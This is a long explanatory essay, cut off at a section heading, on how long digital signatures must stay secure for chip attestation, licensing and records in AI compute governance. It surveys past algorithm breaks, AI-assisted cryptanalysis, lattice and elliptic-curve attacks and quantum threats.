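# Cryptographic agility for long-lived attestation in AI compute governance

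## What does an AI chip's signature prove, and how long must it hold?

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the specialised chips, also called accelerators, that train and run it. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send abroad, and notes that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. A government that wants to know where the chips are, or what they are computing, can send inspectors or have the chips report this themselves. If it relies on the chips, it needs some reason to believe their reports.

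Most proposals use digital signatures to provide that reason. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key signs data, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it. A chip signs statements about what it is, where it is or what it runs, and it accepts only firmware and licences that carry a valid signature from the right party. Signature schemes weaken over time as mathematicians find better attacks and computers get faster, and a large quantum computer would break the most widely used ones. A chip may stay in a data centre for most of a decade, and people may want to consult its records for even longer. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm in a working system while keeping it secure and running. Whether a chip has this ability depends largely on choices that engineers make years before anyone knows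 which algorithm will fail.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists the properties that users rely on. Pre-image resistance means that nobody who has only a hash can find a file that produces it. Second pre-image resistance means that nobody who has a file can find a different file with the same hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can find any two files that share a hash. It is the hardest of these to keep, because an attacker who tries files at random can expect a collision after about 2^(*n*/2) attempts for a hash of *n* bits. SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit hashes, should therefore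 have had 80 bits of collision resistance, meaning that finding a collision would take about 2^80 steps.

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message, the owner hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. A recipient hashes the message again and checks that the hash, the signature and the public key fit together. Changing one bit of the message changes the hash, so the check fails. The scheme is secure only if nobody can work out the private key, or forge a valid signature, from public information. In ECDSA, the widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme, that would require solving a problem that ordinary computers cannot solve at the sizes in use.

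A public key is only a number and does not show who owns it. A certificate provides this information in a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. Certificates form chains. A chip manufacturer uses a heavily guarded root key to certify a few intermediate keys, and uses those to certify the key inside each chip. Someone who already has the manufacturer's root public key can then verify a chip they have never seen before by checking each certificate in the chain.

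### One attestation from start to finish

An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, firmware or state that the chip signs so that a remote party can check it. That party, or the program acting for it, is the verifier.

The work begins in the factory. Each chip receives a device key, a private key that no other chip has, and the manufacturer signs an endorsement, a certificate vouching that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Later, each time the chip powers on, a small piece of code starts first. This code and the keys it uses are the root of trust, the part of the chip that users trust without anything else checking it. It hashes the first block of firmware before running it, that block hashes the next one, and so on. In a common arrangement the chip folds each hash into a running value,

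*m*(new) = H( *m*(old) ‖ H(code) ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Firmware that loads late in the sequence can add to the running value but cannot steer it back to a figure that would hide what loaded earlier. The final value is the chip's measurement.

The verifier then sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip combines the nonce with its measurement and any other claims, such as its serial number, signs them all with its device key, and returns the claims, the signature and its certificates. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, that the signature is valid under the device's public key, and that each certificate is valid under the key above it, up to the manufacturer's root. It also checks the keys against the manufacturer's list of withdrawn keys and compares the measurement with the values that approved firmware should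 produce. If any check fails, it rejects the report. The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a chip's owner could record a report made with approved firmware, install different firmware and keep sending the old report.

A successful check proves only that someone able to sign with the device key signed these exact bytes after the verifier chose the nonce. To conclude that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, the verifier must also assume that the key has never left the chip, that the root of trust measured the firmware accurately, that the manufacturer endorsed only real chips, and that nobody can forge the signature scheme. Hardware engineers worry most about the physical assumptions, with good reason. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how disturbing an unprotected chip's voltage at the moment it checks a firmware signature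 can make it accept unsigned firmware. But such an attack has to be repeated on each chip, whereas a break in the signature scheme is mathematical and affects every chip that relies on the scheme at once.

### Five jobs for signatures

Attestation is only one use. A governed chip relies on signatures for five jobs, and they differ in who signs, who checks and when.

The first step is to check the firmware at boot. With secure boot, as Petrie and Aarne explain, a device runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. An owner could still reinstall an old version that the manufacturer signed and later found to be faulty, so some devices add rollback protection. They store a version number in secure memory and reject any older firmware.

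Each chip's device key is endorsed once, in the factory, and every later attestation depends on that endorsement. The chip itself signs the attestations, and may do so daily or every few minutes.

For licences and updates, the authorities sign and the chip verifies. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update to its rules only when *k* out of *n* named parties have signed it. Their sample code hashes the update with SHA-256 and accepts it after counting *k* valid signatures, ignoring unknown and repeated signers. An update may also change the list of signers or the acceptance rule itself. To make owners install updates, they suggest expiring licences that state a minimum firmware version. The owner of a chip with a three-month licence could then avoid a new rule for at most three months.

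Signatures must hold longest when they protect records kept as evidence. In one scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the hardware stores hashes of snapshots of the chip's memory taken at random moments, and an auditor later asks the developer for full snapshots that match. The logs might also stay on site, unread until an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running improved detection software over old logs to catch breaches missed at the time, which works only if the logs can still be trusted.

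### Which proposals need them, and what exists

Location verification requires the least from the chip. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes servers in known places that send a chip a short message, a ping, and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the ping came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The timing limits how far away the replying machine can be but doesn't identify it. A signature over a fresh nonce, made with the device key, is needed to show that the machine was the chip in question and not a cheap computer left in its place.

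Offline licensing goes further by requiring the chip to have a valid licence to operate. The chip uses up the licence as it computes, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this into the silicon with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that each control an essential operation of the chip. Each block issues its own nonce, waits for a licence signed over that nonce, and halts its part of the chip when its allowance reaches zero. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than one per cent of an NVIDIA H100.

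Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious design and use signatures for all five jobs. An added processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors what the accelerator does, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate of compliance, so the developer need not reveal the work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes the design for agreements between states that do not trust one another.

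Parts of this already exist. According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA have many of the features such policies would need, though their makers did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Petrie and Aarne report that two firms, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on credible records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's version, keys in the processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software that loaded first. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He lists on-chip metering, in which he includes Petrie's security blocks and flexHEGs, among the mechanisms that still require research.

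Location checks have moved fastest. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a wider export-control compliance programme. The company will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. CSET's own September 2026 report,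 *Tracking AI Chips*, rates a central ping system backed by physical inspections as the best option, affordable but not cheap. It expects this system to produce leads for investigators but leave significant gaps.

Legislation is behind the engineering. The rules on computing power that Ansari surveys in the European Union, the United States and Britain rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. The main American bill on the chips themselves, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a legislative tracker, records a 42–0 committee vote in the House of Representatives on 26 March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in mid-November the bill was one of three under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, and that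 negotiators expected to publish the final text in December.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not lead to any signed reports. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. But *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which counts periodic on-site audits as one such mechanism. Company attestations, in the ordinary sense of written declarations by the firm, would also qualify. The bill also does not extend to licensing. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by CAIS Action Fund supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in it requires a kill switch or a geofence. The committee's text also calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which is an odd standard for hardware that will still be running years later.

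### How long the signatures must hold

The five jobs place very different demands on a signature scheme.

| Job | Who signs | Who checks | How long the scheme must resist forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking firmware at boot | Manufacturer | The chip | Until the last chip leaves service |
| Endorsing device keys | Manufacturer | Verifier | Until nobody relies on any report from the chip |
| Signing attestations | The chip | Verifier | Until the check is over, for each live report |
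| Authorising licences or updates | Manufacturer, regulator or *k* of *n* parties | The chip | Until the last chip leaves service |
| Keeping records as evidence | The chip or an auditor | Inspector or court, later | As long as anyone may dispute the record |

A live attestation needs its signature to resist forgery for the shortest time. The verifier has just chosen the nonce, so someone who learns to forge signatures next year cannot affect today's check. If an inspector files the same report as evidence, the nonce no longer protects it, because by the time someone disputes the report, a forger may be able to produce an equally convincing one.

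How long chips last is partly guesswork. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an old generation of accelerators drops out of frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. Older chips can go on serving customers for years after that. Petrie and Aarne also allow one to four years to build flexHEG hardware into the leading chips, so it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total for such chips to displace the others at the frontier. A manufacturer that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034, and its engineers may have settled the chips' cryptography near the start of that period.

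Agreements can last much longer. Several proposals that Ansari reviews take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. That treaty has been in force since 1970, six years before public-key cryptography was first published.

Cryptographic algorithms often stay in use long after their weaknesses are known. Barker and colleagues recount that in 2005 researchers showed SHA-1 to be weaker than its promised 80 bits of security. In 2006, NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, and it now recommends moving away from the function entirely by the end of 2030. The encryption standard AES came out in 2001, but Triple DES, the stopgap that preceded it, remained permissible until 2024. For RSA signatures, the minimum key size rose from 1,024 bits in 2000 to 2,048 in 2013. Barker and colleagues conclude from the RSA case that a device that cannot move to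 a larger key size has to be replaced.

They define agility with this history in mind, as "the capabilities needed to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms" while preserving security and ongoing operations. A computing system must be able to adopt new algorithms and stop using vulnerable ones without disruption. In a protocol, the parties must also be able to communicate throughout the change. A governed chip has to meet both the system and the protocol requirements, because it is a system in its own right and its reports are useless to a verifier that cannot read the new signatures. The requirement to stop using vulnerable algorithms is easy to neglect, but a chip that adds a new algorithm and still accepts the broken one gains very little.

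The governance proposals do little to meet that definition. Petrie and Aarne say that signatures on updates should "ideally" resist quantum computers, and they repeat "ideally" when they list the hardware for public-key cryptography. Their design would allow a change of algorithm, because updates can rewrite the acceptance rule, but they do not work out how to make the change.

Petrie's off-switch is more definite about time and less flexible. Its calculations assume five years of licences. The main design uses ECDSA and wires the authorities' public keys into the circuit, where nobody can change them after manufacture. As insurance, he recommends a mixture of blocks on each chip that use different algorithms, including some that resist quantum computers, and some blocks that use no cryptography. This is diversity rather than agility in NIST's sense, but it could still work well, since an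 attacker has to defeat most of the blocks to get a useful chip, and breaking ECDSA would defeat only the blocks that use it.

Anyone can calculate how long the blocks without cryptography will stay secure. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a licence consists of 50 of them that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences over five years, half the secret is public. An attacker then knows about 25 of any 50 bits picked at random and must guess the rest, which takes up to 2^25 attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second. The same calculation isn't possible for ECDSA, because nobody knows when someone will find a better attack or build a large enough quantum computer.

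To compare these durations, suppose that a manufacturer starts selling a fleet of one million accelerators in 2027, and that each stays in service for eight years and signs one report a day. That is about ten times as many chips as Fleet Intelligence covers now, and as many as Petrie assumes in his calculations. The first chips retire in 2035, and those sold later retire after that. Each chip signs 2,922 reports in its life and the fleet signs about 2.9 billion, all of which trace back to a million endorsements and a handful of the manufacturer's keys. If the same fleet had gone on sale in 2004 with SHA-1 in its signatures, the first weakness would have become known in the fleet's second year and NIST's deadline for federal agencies would have passed in its seventh, while every chip was still in service.

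## How do signature algorithms fail, and how much warning do they give?

A forger can get a valid signature on a false statement by breaking the mathematics of the signature scheme or its hash function, by exploiting a mistake in the hardware or software that implements the scheme, or by taking a private key out of a chip and signing with it. A mathematical break affects everyone who uses the scheme, and they need a new algorithm. A faulty implementation affects only the products that contain it, and a patch or new keys may be enough. Researchers have extracted private keys from commercial chips by physical means, and a new algorithm does not prevent this, because the chip still has to hold a private key.

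Past failures came with between zero and twelve years of warning. In the table, a warning is the first published result that weakened the algorithm, and a practical break is the first public demonstration on actual files or keys.

| What failed | First warning | First practical break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, a hash function | 1996 | 2008, a forged certificate | 12 years |
| SHA-1, a hash function | 2005 | 2017, two files with one hash | 12 years |
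| Rainbow, a signature scheme | 2020 | 2022, keys recovered on a laptop | 16 months |
| HAWK, a signature scheme | 2025 | 2026, keys recovered at a small test size | About a year |
| Infineon's RSA keys (ROCA) | None | 2017, keys recovered from public keys | None |

### MD5 and SHA-1

MD5 dates from the early 1990s and returns 128-bit hashes, so finding a collision should have taken about 2^64 steps. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its compression function, and specialists began advising designers to use other hash functions. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions for the full MD5 in 2004.

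An attacker can turn a collision into a forgery by preparing two documents with the same hash, one harmless and one malicious, and asking an authority to sign the harmless one. The signature covers only the hash, so it is also valid for the malicious document. The collisions of 2004 were awkward to use this way because both files had to begin identically. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed that limit with a chosen-prefix collision, which starts from any two files and adds computed blocks to each until the hashes match. At the end of 2008 Stevens, Alexander Sotirov and others used a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to carry out the attack. They bought an ordinary website certificate from a company that still signed with MD5, then copied its signature onto another certificate that let them vouch for any website.

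The first known hostile use of an MD5 collision came to light in 2012, when researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in the Middle East. The attackers had obtained a certificate from a minor Microsoft service that issued licences for remote-desktop servers. The service still used MD5, and its certificates led back to a Microsoft root key. The attackers used a chosen-prefix collision to produce a certificate that Windows accepted for signing Microsoft's own code, then spread Flame as a Windows update. Stevens examined the certificate and found a collision method different from the published ones, so the attackers had evidently done their own cryptanalysis. By then MD5's users had had sixteen years of warnings, including four since the forged website certificate, but Microsoft had neglected this one service, which was enough to defeat its other precautions.

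The public could follow SHA-1's decline almost step by step. In the 2005 attack, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu reduced the work needed to find a collision from 2^80 steps to 2^69, a factor of about 2,000, which was still too much computation for anyone to try. In February 2017 a team from Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The work took about 2^63 hash computations, or roughly 6,500 years on one processor followed by 110 years on one graphics processor. Three years later Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision on rented graphics processors for less than $100,000, and used it to forge an endorsement of someone's encryption key. NIST's 2010 deadline for federal agencies came six years before the first collision, so anyone who met it was safe.

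### Rainbow

Rainbow is a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables. The signer can solve them using a hidden layered structure, but a forger who doesn't know that structure should find them intractable. In July 2020, NIST named Rainbow one of three signature finalists in its selection of post-quantum standards.

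That October the cryptographer Ward Beullens published attacks that cut the computation needed to break the smallest parameter set by a factor of about a million, though it was still far too much to be practical. In February 2022 he published another attack, which took an average of 53 hours on a laptop to recover a private key from a public key of the smallest size in Rainbow's second-round submission. NIST standardised other schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that SIKE, an encryption scheme in the same competition, was also broken with an hour's work on a laptop.

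SHA-1 weakened mainly through refinements of one line of attack, so observers could extrapolate its decline. Rainbow weakened because of a new idea, which extrapolation could not have predicted. Rainbow had been public for seventeen years, but this was weaker evidence of security than it seemed because far fewer people had studied it than had studied SHA-1. If accelerators stay in service for eight years, a warning period as long as SHA-1's would outlast them, even if the warning came on the day of sale. Rainbow's sixteen months would cover one sixth of that service life, and are near the low end of the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for getting new security hardware into leading chips.

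### ROCA and other faults of implementation

An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to find them. The owner is supposed to pick the primes at random. Infineon, a German chip maker, sold chips whose software built each prime *p* from a formula,

*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes, or more for larger keys, and only *k* and *a* are random. The formula makes primes quicker to find but leaves far too little to chance. A group led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic noticed the pattern in public keys, told Infineon in February 2017 and announced the flaw that October under the name ROCA. A quick test on a public key showed whether it was vulnerable. Recovering the private key then took at most 97 processor-days for a 1,024-bit key and about 140 processor-years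 for a 2,048-bit one. The researchers put the second figure at $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing, which is a modest sum if the key belongs to a manufacturer or a government.

The faulty software had been in use since 2012 or earlier, in products that had passed formal security certification. It was in national identity cards and in the security modules of laptops from several large makers. Estonia suspended the certificates of about 750,000 cards in early November 2017. The chip in these cards could also generate elliptic-curve keys, so Estonia switched cards to those by a remote update instead of replacing them all. RSA itself was not broken, so someone monitoring only the mathematical literature on it would have had no warning. The manufacturer had about eight months' notice.

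The software that verifies signatures can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes an example in a widely used software library. In the signature scheme EdDSA, a signature includes a whole number *s*, and the standard requires the verifier to check that *s* lies between 0 and a fixed limit *n*. The library omitted this check, so anyone with a valid signature could add *n* to *s* and get a second valid signature on the same message. This can cause errors in a system that identifies records by their signatures, though it doesn't allow a forger to sign a new message.

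Docker's *CVE 2026 26007* records a similar omission with worse effects. The software failed to check that a public key belonged to the large mathematical group that ECDSA requires, so an attacker could supply a key from a tiny group, for which signatures were easy to forge. The flaw affected only one family of curves, and an automated discovery engine is among those credited with finding it. Replacing an old algorithm brings this risk back because it requires new code, and ML-DSA software has already had bugs. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found implementation errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it moved on to the algorithms themselves.

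### HAWK

HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme that protected its private key with lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's private key was in effect a hidden transformation from one lattice to another. NIST called for additional signature schemes in 2022. By May 2026 it had narrowed them to nine, of which HAWK was the only lattice scheme, according to The Hacker News. Experts had reviewed HAWK over two rounds and two years.

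The warning came in 2025, when Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work in a lattice of about half the dimension. They did not have an example of such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one, and Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026.

| Parameter set | Cost before | Cost after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a test size | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
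| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^42 times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106 times |

The figures for the two larger sizes are estimates, in elementary logic operations. Those sizes are the ones meant for use, and they are still infeasible to attack. At the test size, the full attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, and Anthropic's code checks a recovered key by signing a message with it.

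The model's work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It ran as several agents that exchanged messages, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly helped with organisation. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication. Doubling the parameters would have restored its security, but the larger keys would have made HAWK uncompetitive.

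Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the review process worked as intended. But chip designers should worry that overturning a security estimate that had survived two years of expert attention cost only a hundred thousand dollars and took two and a half days. There is no reason to think that only one company can spend that much. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports successful attacks on eight published constructions. Olejnik and Naskrecki had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks and kept only those that passed exact tests. One of the broken constructions was a hash function for signatures, for which they found two readable messages of equal length with the same hash. In every case the flaw was in how the designers had built on a hard problem, and the problem itself stayed hard. The Hacker News also reports on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191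 code-breaking tasks, on which five models each broke between 6 and 12 of the full-strength schemes in the harder tier.

New attacks can now take longer to check than to find. In a separate project, Mythos Preview took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was right. Some reported attacks turn out to be wrong. In early August 2026, Daniel Simon, of Amazon's cloud division, posted a draft with a quantum algorithm that would have broken some lattice cryptography, but fprox soon reported in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that it did not. In April 2024, a quantum attack on lattices by Yilei Chen stood for eight days before other researchers found the error. A manufacturer that permanently retired an algorithm because of either draft would have discarded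 a sound one.

### The attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a result about the family of lattices behind ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum signature standard. Much of lattice cryptography depends on Learning with Errors (LWE), in which an attacker must solve many linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. A plain version needs a very large table of numbers as its public key. To save space, designers replace each *n*-by-*n* block of the table with a polynomial of *n* coefficients. These polynomials form a small grid, whose size the literature calls the rank, *k*. ML-DSA uses polynomials with 256 coefficients, in a grid that grows from 4 by 4 at its lowest security level to 8 by 7 at its highest.

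Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits the regularity of those polynomials. Its running time is

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, several of whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, gives this formula and leaves out smaller factors. For a fixed rank the time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial in *n* but much more slowly than an exponential.

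Suppose for illustration that poly(*k*) equals 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. The attack then takes 2^64 steps for *n* = 256, 2^81 for *n* = 512 and 2^100 for *n* = 1,024. Before the attack, cryptographers expected the exponent to roughly double each time *n* doubled, so the attack most weakens schemes that gain strength by raising *n*. ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and raises *k* instead, which increases the exponent through poly(*k*). FN-DSA, a more compact lattice signature scheme, raises *n* from 512 to 1,024 at its higher security level, and the attack makes that increase less effective than expected.

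The attack is impractical at the sizes in use. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. For comparison, the observable universe contains around 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need vastly less computation but are still far out of reach. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

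Opinions differ on what to conclude. In a statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to move to those standards faster. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a Reuters report in which Anthropic said that its algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards. Aaronson (2026), a specialist in quantum computing, writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody can still regard the structured problems as hard for quantum computers. He had asked in 2022 why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and never got an answer that fully satisfied him. But he saw no imminent danger, and later added that the effect on real systems may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the overhead that comes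 from the rank.

These positions are compatible because they concern different periods. NIST's confidence is well founded for signatures that a verifier checks this year. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, combinations of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems that allow quick replacement of any one scheme. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises current users to do nothing yet, since a hurried change of keys or algorithms is more likely to cause harm than the attack is. That is sensible for a web server, which its owner can update next year, but a chip designer whose choice will be fixed until 2035 has to decide now how much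 to rely on the rank.

### Classical attacks from a result in complexity theory

In a footnote, CIRG mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers and are "slightly subexponential". These attacks come from a surprising result of October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science, concerns puzzles in which one must set *n* yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of short conditions. According to the hypothesis, the hardest puzzles take time that grows exponentially, as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. An OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes time 2^(*n*/*f*(*n*)), where *f*(*n*) grows without limit. Anthropic published its own refutation about six hours later.

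Code-breaking problems can be rewritten as puzzles of this kind, so a faster way to solve the puzzles is in principle a faster way to break codes. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, rewrites structured LWE in this way. The simplest version of the attack assumes that the secret consists only of zeros and ones. Unlike ordinary lattice attacks, the attack does not search for short vectors.

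*f*(*n*) hardly grows, which is a problem for an attacker. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) compares it to the square root of the number of digits in *n*, divided by a smaller correction. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that even the better version of the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility until the puzzle has 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is too large for any computer to store.

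There is now a similar result for elliptic curves, the basis of ECDSA. At the end of October, a group in Bochum that included Akshima and Eike Kiltz published an algorithm for ordinary computers that recovers a private key on a curve of *b* bits in expected time 2^(O(*b*/(log *b*)^(1/4))). The best general method until then took exponential time, about 2^128 operations for P-256, a common 256-bit curve. In the Slovak-language news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo notes that the group did not estimate the work needed to break P-256 and that nobody has publicly recovered a key this way. The formula alone doesn't give that estimate, because the O hides an unknown constant. If the constant were one half, breaking P-256 would take about 2^76 operations, which would be alarming, but if it were 1, the attack would take about 2^152,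 more than the old method.

*「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?"; Kanno, 2026) works through a follow-up from Zhejiang University that does the same without random choices. Kanno applied the follow-up's procedure to P-256 and found that one step, an exhaustive search through combinations, takes far more work than the entire old method. He sees no grounds to lower the usual 128-bit estimate, but adds that a different way of counting might be faster. Public papers also don't show everything that governments know. The US National Security Agency announced on 2 December that unpublished discoveries affect some cryptography in current use, as quoted in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026).

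### Quantum computers

Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, is the attack on ECDSA and RSA that cryptographers have expected for longest. It uses a quantum computer to find the period of a function, the interval at which its values repeat.

To break RSA, an attacker looks for the prime factors of a public number *N*. They pick a number *a*, divide its successive powers by *N*, and look for the period *r* at which the remainders repeat. With *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so *r* is 4. If *r* is even, *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1 usually share factors with *N*. Here they are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. An ordinary computer finds the period quickly only when *N* is small. A quantum computer can compute the remainders for a vast number of powers in superposition and then use interference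 to find the period.

In ECDSA the private key is a number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* = *dG* on a curve, where *G* is a publicly known point. The function *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xG* + *yQ* has the same value when *x* increases by *d* and *y* decreases by 1, so its period reveals *d*. A quantum computer can find that period with Shor's algorithm. Larger keys add little protection, because the algorithm's work grows only as a modest power of the key's length.

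The obstacle is engineering. Quantum bits, or qubits, make errors so often that hundreds of physical qubits may have to act together as one reliable "logical" qubit. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. The newer method takes longer, but it needs less than a twentieth as many qubits of the same assumed quality.

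Elliptic curves are easier targets because their keys are much shorter. In March 2026, researchers at Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. The attack would need fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that use most of the computing resources. In the same month, a group from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic proposed a machine that holds individual atoms in place with light and would break P-256 in a few days with about 26,000 physical qubits. Google's estimate assumes much faster machines, but the Oratomic figure shows how much the number of qubits depends on the type of hardware. Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, describes a further improvement from October, a circuit for adding two points on the curve, which is the operation that Shor's algorithm repeats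 most. The circuit uses 893 qubits without exceeding Google's limit on Toffoli gates. Ivezic also examines a claim that this would reduce the number of physical qubits by a quarter.

Ninety million operations is about 2^26, while the new attack on ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000. Because of that gap, CIRG advises against delaying the move away from ECDSA and RSA, even though their replacements have just lost some of their theoretical support.

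Quantum computing should give more warning than a mathematical discovery, because someone has to build the machine. But the warning is less dependable than it seems, since the size of the necessary machine keeps shrinking and a government that owned one might keep it secret. The short answer in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* (Bernstein, 2025) is no. Bernstein grants that public quantum computers are still too small, then lists other reasons for calm, each beginning with "hopefully": the attacker may not be far ahead of the public, the attacker may be unable to afford many targets, or quantum computing may fail.

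## What can a forger do once an algorithm is broken, and what becomes of old records?

Breaking a signature scheme only lets an attacker forge new messages, whereas breaking an encryption scheme lets them read old ones. An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today, store it and decrypt it years later, and the sender can do nothing about the stored copies. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of this attack. The eavesdropper has to pay for storage and later for quantum computation, and senders can multiply the computation cost by changing keys more often.

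Signatures contain nothing for an eavesdropper to decrypt later, and breaking an algorithm does not undo live checks that were made before the break. A forger who breaks ECDSA can make new signatures, but these harm only the chips and verifiers that still accept ECDSA. If a fleet stops accepting an algorithm before anyone breaks it, the break does not affect the fleet's live checks.

Breaking an algorithm can undermine old records because people will check them again. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) contrasts such records with electronic bank transfers. Transfers already made remain valid if someone later breaks the function that authenticates them, but breaking the hash function behind a system of dated records puts every earlier date in doubt.

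### What a forger gains from each job

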